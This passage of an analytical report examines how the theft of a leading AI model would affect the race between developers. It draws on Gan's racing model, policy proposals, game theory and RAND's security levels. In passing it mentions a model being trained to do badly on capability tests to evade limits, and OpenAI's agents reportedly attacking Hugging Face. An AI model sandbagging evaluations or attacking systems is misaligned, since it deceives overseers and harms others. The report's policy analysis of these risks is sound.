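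On these numbers, the race removes 51 months that could have gone to safety work. But American developers are only about half a year ahead of Chinese ones, so they could use few of those months unless China slowed down too.

### How danger builds up

Each developer in the model divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Total computing power doubles every six months, and better models make research more productive, so progress accelerates. A developer at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway up Gan's capability scale and only 3 more to reach the top.

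The danger at any moment is:

(danger of having the model + danger of each step up × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Both kinds of danger grow with capability and shrink as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share multiplies all later danger by about 0.36. The monthly dangers add up to a total hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

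A developer that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at each level with a dangerous model in use. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge matters much more than the extra months of danger. If safety research taught nobody anything, slowing down would only add danger, and full speed would be best even under a common rule. The case for pacing therefore depends on developers using the extra time for productive safety research.

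The developers in Gan's model race for three reasons. They prefer earlier profits, discounting later ones by 3 percent a year. Each counts only its own loss from a catastrophe that would ruin all three developers. They also compete for a commercial prize that an early developer is more likely to win, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan combines these reasons into a hurdle, the amount by which a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a developer will accept it. Three developers acting as one would accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer would require a cut of 8.3 points, 7.5 of which come from the contest for the prize.

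### What each month of delay saves

The table shows what happens when all three developers devote the same share of their computing power to capability research. The risk figures come from Gan, and the author calculated some of the durations using Gan's formula.

| Share for capability research | Months to the top of the scale | Months gained | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 | 0 | 75% |
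| 25% | 22 | 4 | 66% |
| 10% | 28 | 10 | 52% |
| 7.7% | 30 | 12 | 47% |
| 5% | 33 | 15 | 40% |
| 0.06% (best common rule) | 69 | 51 | 6% |

The early months lower the risk the most. The first 12 lower it by 28 percentage points, or 2.3 points each, while the other 39 lower it by 41, or about 1 point each.

American developers could probably pause for at most a year without China's agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms.

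A more cautious assumption is that developers can delay by as many months as they are ahead. With a six-month lead, they could reduce the risk from 75 to about 61 percent. If a theft left them only two months ahead, they could reduce it to about 71 percent. The theft would leave the risk about 10 percentage points higher, even if the stolen model itself never did any harm.

### Where the numbers come from

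The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which offered them "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain. In the same example, having outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government cap it would reduce the chance of an AI takeover to around 40 percent. Gan assigns that 40 percent to a more specific measure, a 12-month pause in the growth of computing power at the start of the period, and uses it to set how quickly safety research reduces danger.

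Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The first row of the table is therefore an input, and the model calculates only what would happen at other speeds.

The contest and the shared danger reinforce each other. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If developers still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Removing the contest therefore closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if developers already count all the danger from their research.

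Pacing is less valuable when the starting risk is lower. Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, which the common rule lowers to 3.8 percent. The cut is still proportionally large, but it is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

The method fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes developers settle on the 50 percent share. The same 75 percent risk is spread over fewer months, so each month spent with a dangerous model carries more risk and delay gains less. In these cases, if Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, developers still race as fast as the model allows.

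The method also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because impatience and the shared danger are then enough to push developers past the 50 percent share without any contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't for a full-speed race, which should be riskier, but 75 percent is still a high estimate.

The 69-month figure is less reliable than the 30-month one. It assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months for almost six years, a rise of about 2,900 times, while developers use less than a thousandth of it to improve their models. Gan also assumes that each developer chooses its research share once and keeps it, so none can react to a theft halfway through.

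### What a theft does to the reward for speed

In Gan's contest, a developer's chance *p* of winning the prize depends on how many months before its rival it arrives. The gain from arriving slightly sooner is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for a leader with a 0.9 chance of winning and 0.25 when the two sides are level. An extra month can decide a close race but adds little for a leader that is almost sure to win. Gan doesn't discuss theft, so applying the model to a victim and a thief is this report's own step. If a theft erased that leader's advantage, the gain from extra speed would nearly triple.

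Today's lead is much too short for that. At the contest strength Gan uses, the leader needs a lead of about 29 months to have a 0.9 chance of winning. A six-month lead gives a chance of 0.61, at which *p*(1 − *p*) is already 0.24. A theft that wiped out this lead would raise the reward by only 5 percent.

After a theft, the victim also has less to lose from a catastrophe, because its chance of winning the prize is smaller. Gan's hurdle includes this effect. The table assumes two developers and a prize worth three times the value of either company without it.

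| Victim's lead | Victim's chance of the prize | *p*(1 − *p*) | Victim's hurdle | Thief's hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 months | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 0.61 | 0.24 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Losing a six-month lead raises the victim's hurdle by about a sixth, which makes the victim somewhat less willing to accept delay. The thief becomes slightly more willing, because it now has more to lose. Stafford and colleagues also found that catching up can make a rival more careful, though for a different reason.

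A rival 29 months behind has a lower hurdle than one six months behind, because it has little chance of winning however hard it races. This fits older models of patent races, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms watch each other's progress and those that fall behind become discouraged. The economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers, among others, developed these models. Stealing a model could bring a discouraged rival back into the race.

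The theft matters much more if a short lead is nearly decisive. If the contest were five times as sensitive to arrival dates, a six-month lead would give the leader a 90% chance of winning, and losing that lead would nearly triple the reward for speed. Such sensitivity is unlikely in a commercial market, where customers can switch to a better model later. But governments may see the race that way if they expect the first very powerful AI to settle who dominates the world.

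A theft could also add a competitor. In Gan's model, when four developers race instead of three, they put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent risk. But the newcomer in that model has as much computing power as each of the others, and a thief short of chips would have less.

### Slowing down alone

One developer can achieve little by slowing down while the others continue. If one of Gan's three developers cuts its capability research to the level of the best common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. They slow down a little because each now has a better chance of the prize and so more to lose in a catastrophe. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three.

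A developer that has just been robbed has even less reason to try this, because it has no lead left to spend.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competitors would keep racing however great the danger became. If a catastrophe would harm everyone equally no matter who caused it, a competitor faces the same harm whether it deploys first or waits for a rival to do so. Its choice then depends only on the prize.

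This contradicts Gan's model, in which more danger generally gives developers a stronger reason to slow down. The models differ because Gan's developers make a catastrophe less likely by slowing down, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, so waiting protects nobody. Tan's assumption suits a thief that will clearly use the stolen model whatever the victim does, but it is too pessimistic about a thief that lacks chips or also fears losing control. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, but OpenAI did pause some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

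### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the agreement is voluntary and calls for the companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

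The accord includes no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed as before, but that it could reduce the danger if the audits lead companies to do more safety work. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk from racing falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

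The racing figure probably understates how much the audits help. Developers in the model respond to the higher safety share by putting the remaining 75 percent of their computing power into capability research, which leaves nothing for customers. They can do this only because Gan assigns no value to revenue from customers. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably offset less of the safety gain.

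A theft wouldn't give the companies a reason to leave the accord, because the accord doesn't require them to slow down. But a company rushing after a theft could make its audits shorter and shallower and still claim to be complying.

### Limits on American developers

A limit that the US government enforced would do more. The AI Futures Project proposes a temporary pause, followed by rules that allow some progress. For example, companies might have to use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Another rule would let them use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The group's preferred long-term rule is a cap on risk, with outside assessors estimating how dangerous each company's plans are.

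The nine-month rule would work badly after a theft, because the thief could immediately use the victim's newest model for AI research while the victim had to use one nine months older. A minimum share for safety research would work better, since it would slow the victim somewhat but wouldn't leave the thief with a better model for research than the victim could use.

Any purely American limit is weakened by the fact that the United States can speed up again if China is about to overtake it, although the AI Futures Project presents this as a safeguard. The theft of a leading model would look like that moment, even if the thief couldn't build a successor for a long time. To make the limit last, the government would have to decide in advance how close a rival may come before the government lifts it, and judge closeness by the rival's ability to build the next model instead of by the model it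 has stolen.

Developers have also discussed limiting themselves. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up. They add that Altman and other American AI leaders soon voiced support. OpenAI has since asked other developers to accept common limits.

A common limit on capability needs a measure that companies can't easily manipulate. The AI Futures Project suggests a combined score from many tests, some of them private. A company might train its model to do badly on these tests, but auditors could reveal its real ability by training a copy on the same tasks.

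A thief that steals a model already at the limit has a model as capable as the limit allows, and has no duty to stop there. But it would still have to build a more capable successor. The American companies could therefore stay at the limit for roughly as long as that would take, provided they could track the thief's progress.

### Cheating in secret

Gan expects voluntary promises to fail because each developer would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because the two firms in their model can respond to each other. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a catastrophe becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If both firms are level with safety knowledge, each may keep to that rate because it expects that speeding up would lead the other to start racing.

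Whether this works depends on the danger. Both firms race if it is low, and if it is high, they can pace regardless of what each expects the other to do. At levels in between, they may either pace or race, even though both would usually be better off pacing. In one example, a leader facing a rival that will race regardless earns only about 1.5 percent more by racing than by waiting for the rival to catch up first, but that is enough to make it race.

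Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle range. Suppose rivals see a new model only when its developer releases it, six months after building it, and safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development. A firm that cheats at full speed gains three months on its rival before the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, a firm benefits from cheating even though a race will follow. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend letting outside evaluators such as METR follow what companies are building internally.

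A theft makes this kind of secrecy one-sided. The thief can examine the victim's most advanced model, but the victim doesn't know what the thief is building with it. The victim would have reason to fear that the thief was secretly ahead, and outside evaluators at American companies couldn't reassure the victim about a foreign rival.

Theft also damages trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop for good, but neither knows whether the other is the type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. With more trust they may stop at once, and with very high trust they are very unlikely to race forever.

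Observing a rival sooner doesn't always help. A firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to let the rival stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that at middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can prevent an early halt, and only very fast detection makes one possible again. A victim that only slightly improved its intelligence on the thief might therefore make an agreement less likely.

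### Plan A

The most ambitious alternative is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes it as a verified deal between the two countries to slow down, be open about research and spread AI widely.

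In their summary of the interview, Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did so. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than 10 billion dollars and add at most about 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project could still run on smuggled chips, but it would fall behind the open ones.

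If these claims are right, Plan A would survive a theft better than any purely American limit. A thief inside the agreement could use the stolen model on a large scale only in data centres that other countries inspect. The AI Futures Project also wants all AI research made public under such a deal, which would leave few research secrets to steal.

Efficient algorithms are the main threat to Plan A. In an online discussion of the plan, one commenter asked about a variant in which American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories but publish nothing. Once both governments knew how to run superintelligence on modest hardware, each could do so secretly. A stolen model that needed few chips could also be run secretly under Plan A itself, because inspectors at large data centres wouldn't see it. The plan includes measures to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but it can't rule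 them out.

Reaching a deal is the harder part. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, happens at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe if it does. A theft just before the talks would make American officials less inclined to trust Beijing. But it would also shrink the American lead, and protecting that lead is one of the main reasons to refuse a deal.

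### Reassuring the thief

A victim could also try to make its rival less afraid of losing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use "restraint" to mean not making such threats, rather than leaving a thief unpunished. They want to prevent a rival from starting a war out of fear that American AI is about to leave it defenceless, and they don't ask the United States to slow down or give up its lead.

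The United States could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how its models behave. It could also try to make an attack on a rival's survival technically difficult, although some of the methods Patell and Guest discuss depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to making such a promise believable. A government that gained overwhelming power might lose almost nothing by breaking its promise, compared with what it could win. And even if today's leaders are sincere, their successors may not be, or the leaders may change their minds once they are able to dominate. Patell and Guest accept that the promise would be hard to believe if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain such power. They think it could still help in practice, since a rival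 unsure about American power and intentions may need only a little reassurance to decide against war.

Keeping a lead could give the United States time to slow down when a model looks dangerous, but a growing lead could also frighten the rival, which may then attack or take more risks with its own AI. Reassuring the rival addresses this danger without giving up the time to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, making a rival less hostile lets the leader be safer with the same lead.

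A thief has more to fear once the victim starts to pull ahead again, as in *AI 2027*, than just after the theft, when both have the same model. A victim that responds to a theft by accelerating therefore needs to reassure the thief more than one that only hardens its defenses. But a government trying to outpace a country that has just stolen from it will find it politically hard to make that country promises, and the thief will have good reason to doubt them.

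## Racing when the next model may also be stolen

A victim that speeds up after a theft gains little if the thief takes the next model too. Better security makes speeding up more worthwhile because the victim is more likely to keep its new lead. But better security can also give both sides a stronger reason to race. The strongest protection also takes years to build and slows research.

### When racing stops paying

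Suppose that racing would give the victim a new lead worth *V*, and that the thief then steals the new model with probability *q*. Compared with carrying on at its normal pace, the victim gains:

(1 − *q*) × *V* − cost of racing − added risk of disaster

As an illustration, if the lead is worth 100 units, the cost is 20 and the added risk is 30, racing is worthwhile only if *q* is below 50 percent. But a second theft would both cancel the new lead and give the thief a better model than it could have stolen otherwise. If that better model does the victim another 25 units of harm, the threshold falls to 40 percent. The victim then gains 25 units by racing if *q* is 20 percent and loses 25 if *q* is 60 percent.

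The extra harm could be large if the new model is good at AI research. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argues that unreleased models are the most valuable target for this reason. It adds that a thief could distil a stolen model into smaller ones that need fewer chips, so a chip shortage would hold the thief back less.

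The formula underestimates how much of its lead the victim keeps when a theft comes late. Suppose the lead would last 12 months and the thief has an even chance of stealing the model during that time, with the same risk each month. The victim then keeps its lead for 8.7 months on average, rather than the 6 months the formula gives. This gives a victim that expects another theft a reason to use its new model quickly, with even less testing.

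Nobody can measure *q*, but the first theft is evidence that it is high, even if the victim has since closed the route the thief used. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, reports that security professionals polled anonymously at AI security workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

### Theft as an argument against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include theft in a broader argument that a country harms itself by racing. They start from the view that the first country with AGI could dominate all the others. On that view each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. They then lower two of the payoffs:

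| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

Only the order of these numbers matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because of the dangers of a race, such as nuclear war or losing control of the AI. They lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt a country could get far enough ahead to dominate. A slightly better model may not be enough for dominance, and a country that falls behind can steal the leader's weights or sabotage its data centres. Theft is one of several reasons, and they don't say how much of the reduction it explains.

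With the new numbers, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. The table alone therefore doesn't show that racing is a mistake. The argument also depends on the further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. A government that has just lost its best model to that rival will find this hard to believe, although the rival may have wanted the model for spying rather than racing.

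The table also leaves out how theft changes the value of losing. If a country that falls behind can steal the leader's model, losing is worth more than 0. If losing is worth more than 1, holding back is at least as good as racing whatever the rival does. The United States has very capable spies and might count on this. But it would have to steal the model in time, and its rival would have built that model in a hurry.

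Better security would undo this part of the argument, because a leader that could protect its weights would have a better chance of getting far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI could help developers secure their weights, but they think a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to stop a capable state from stealing them.

### How security can encourage a race

Hardening therefore also gives both sides more reason to hurry, because winning the race is worth more and losing it does more harm when a model is difficult to steal. In the example, hardening that cut the chance of theft from 60 to 20 percent would turn a loss of 25 from racing into a gain of 25, before the cost of the hardening. If the race also imposed 60 units of risk on everyone else, better security would have made a harmful race attractive to the victim.

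Gan reaches a similar conclusion by considering the opposite case, in which every developer publishes its capability research at once. All of them would work from the same knowledge, so nobody could get ahead and speed would no longer help anyone win the commercial prize. Each developer's research would also make everyone's models more dangerous, so each would weigh all the danger it added. In Gan's model, developers would then slow down as much as they would under the best common rule.

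The table compares this with races in which arriving first matters less or more than in Gan's main example.

| | Share of computing for capability research | Months to the top of the scale | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Arriving first half as decisive | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Main example | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Arriving first twice as decisive | 95% | 15 | 81% |

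The second row suggests that weak security could lower the risk considerably if it made arriving first half as decisive. But theft reduces the incentive to race less than publication does, because the thief gets the victim's work without sharing its own and can still hope to pull ahead. The thief also gets the work late, and Gan notes that any delay in publishing would restore some of developers' reason to race. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would benefit from anything American developers published.

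The main counterargument is that a developer with a longer lead can delay longer for safety work, which lowers the risk in Gan's model. The thief may also be careless. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, points out that plans for controlling advanced AI depend on cautious developers, and that anyone willing to steal a model under pressure is unlikely to be cautious. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and used to work on security at Anthropic.

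The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a rough idea of when each effect is stronger. In the model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the rival's enmity, which is how much the rival minds losing. Suppose a theft has left the victim with a lead of 0.2, and the thief's enmity is 0.8. If the thief also has an even chance of stealing whatever the victim builds next, losing is only half as bad for the thief, so the thief's effective enmity is 0.4 and the victim's safety is 0.5. Perfect security would raise the effective enmity back to 0.8 and lower the victim's safety to 0.25. The victim would then need a lead of more than 0.4 to be safer than before.

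On this reasoning, hardening immediately increases the pressure to race, while its benefit comes later, as the victim rebuilds its lead. Hardening helps most when the victim can pull ahead quickly and would use some of the new lead for testing. If the victim would use any lead to go even faster, as OpenBrain does in one ending of *AI 2027*, hardening protects the lead without making anyone safer.

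The incentive to race is probably the weaker effect for American developers today. They compete mainly with one another, and security against Chinese spies hardly changes what OpenAI gains by beating Anthropic. The incentive would matter more if governments took over the race and treated it as a contest between two countries.

### What the security levels require

RAND (2024) defined its five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level has a benchmark that lists the minimum measures RAND thinks a developer would need. Each budget below is for a single operation by attackers at that level.

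| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Attackers' budget | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
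| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Up to $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Weights not serving customers stay on a fully isolated network |

The levels are goals that may not be met. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, the measure that protects the later models in *AI 2027*. Some considered the limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

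RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer with an isolated network is still exposed if someone has left a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine. After a theft, a victim could easily make this mistake by fixing only the route the thief used.

### Where developers stand

In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group that draws on AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written in spring 2026, put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It noted that Anthropic had adopted an SL4 measure that lets only approved programs run, and had limited outgoing data, but through its network rather than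 with the hardware limits that SL4 requires.

These are informal estimates, but together they suggest that developers gained less than one level in two years. Beijing would probably make an operation to steal a leading model a top priority, which would leave developers about two levels short. OpenAI has since moved its frontier training offline, so it may now be better protected than the spring assessment suggests.

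Developers also still make basic mistakes. In April 2026, unauthorized users got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. Using a model is very different from copying its weights, but a company that can't control its contractors' access is unlikely to keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

### How long hardening takes

Estimates of the time needed to reach SL5 range from one year to five. Ladish cites an early version of RAND's work, which suggested that the necessary research might take up to five years. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) proposes a national programme of two to three years. Dean's forecast is the shortest, at about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5 for weights, but it assumes that the government makes this a top priority and that AI is already better than people at cybersecurity. Most of the professionals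 Dean polled expected it to take more than six months even with that level of government help.

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be prepared by 2028 or 2029 to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the preparations that can't be rushed. A victim that began them only after a theft would finish years later, when the stolen model would be long out of date. Even a victim that had already finished them would need up to six months to activate SL5, which is about as long as the American lead.

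A developer can take some measures much more quickly, such as reducing the number of people who may use the weights, deleting spare copies, requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and watching for unusual access. The federal government made comparable changes in about a month after the OPM theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also predicts that developers could make some improvements relatively quickly if they coordinated.

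*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes software checks on a model's outputs to catch an attacker smuggling out the weights. The checks are meant to lengthen a secret theft from minutes or hours to days or years, which would move a developer from SL3 towards SL4. None of this stops distillation, which needs its own defenses.

Measures involving buildings, staff and chips take longer to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues want windowless facilities with shielding against electronic eavesdropping, and staff who have passed much deeper background checks. They also want AI chips that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for some of this protection. A developer that wants a different design has to persuade the manufacturer years in advance.

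Confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them, falls somewhere in between. RAND's experts thought in 2024 that it was feasible in the near term but not ready for everyday use. The leaders and experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it the fourth most important priority for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights the eighth.

Better weight security protects only part of a new lead, because a thief could still take the research secrets behind the next model. Dean compares a valuable secret of about one kilobyte with weights of about two terabytes, which are roughly two billion times larger. An employee can also remember a secret and take it to a new job.

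### What hardening costs

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. If that money came out of development and progress slowed in proportion, the victim would work at two-thirds of its normal pace. It would need 36 months to regain a six-month lead over a thief working at half the normal pace, compared with 12 months if the victim worked at full speed. In Gan's model, progress grows only with the square root of the computing power used for research, so the victim would keep about 82 percent of its pace and need 19 months.

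Both figures are too high if someone other than the developer pays. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, and wants the government to own them and run them with companies. Gekker and colleagues also favour public investment in security that no single company could justify commercially. Several of them work for firms that would gain business from their recommendations, but the problem they describe is real, because a developer pays the whole cost of its security while much of the benefit goes to others.

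Adding security to a data centre late could also be expensive, because it could delay the project. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 percent of its total value. The estimate applies to a delay from any cause, and designing the security in from the start would avoid much of that cost.

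Some security measures would slow research however much money a developer had. Thiergart warned in 2025 that dividing information among staff as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry. Many of the best engineers aren't American citizens, and few would agree to move to a remote data centre. Thiergart also considered it an open question whether a company could serve customers at SL5 at all.

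The draft standard would slow the work in several ways. Any system that directly uses a protected model's weights has to sit inside a sealed enclave in a single building. Staff must test and sign all code before it runs there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Large data transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may rule out training one model across several sites, which would be a serious problem for a developer whose chips are in different places.

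Safety research could suffer more than capability research. Researchers need the weights to study what happens inside a model, or to fine-tune it and find out what a thief could do with it, so they would have to work under the strictest rules. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves would take place elsewhere on the secure network, where code can run without full human review. A developer that hardened its security without protecting its safety researchers' time could end up understanding its models less well.

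Acceleration and hardening compete most directly for the engineers who run training systems, because the same people would have to speed up the next run and rebuild the machines around it. They also compete for new data centres and computing power, some of which goes to monitoring. They compete less for researchers, because a company can hire security specialists from other industries. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen in early 2024.

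### Which to do first

The victim can weigh the time hardening takes against the lead it protects. Suppose a new model would give the victim a six-month lead, with a 50 percent chance that the thief steals the model at once. The expected lead is then three months. If hardening first would cut the chance of theft to 20 percent, any delay of less than two and a quarter months is worthwhile. If it would only cut the chance to 40 percent, the delay must be under a month.

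Quick measures pass this test fairly easily, so a victim should take them before it finishes training its next model. Stopping work for years to build an SL5 data centre would fail the test, but the victim can keep training in its old facility while it builds the new one. RAND recommends starting slow measures early, alongside simpler ones, and Nevo argues that preparing for SL5 need not slow AI progress at all. That is plausible for security research and construction, but not once developers have to work under the new rules.

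Until then, a developer could apply the strictest rules to only a few models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends stronger protection for internal models that are more dangerous than anything the company has released, including versions without safeguards. After a theft, the unfinished successor would be the obvious candidate for these rules. Training it would be less convenient, but most other research could continue as before.

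A company will hesitate to tighten security much further alone. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful competitors would then put it under pressure to rush. A government could reduce that pressure by requiring all its leading developers to meet the same standard. This would slow them all relative to the thief, but none would fall behind the others for protecting its weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* expects that, on the default path, SL5 will arrive only after AI can automate AI research, when a stolen model would help the thief most.
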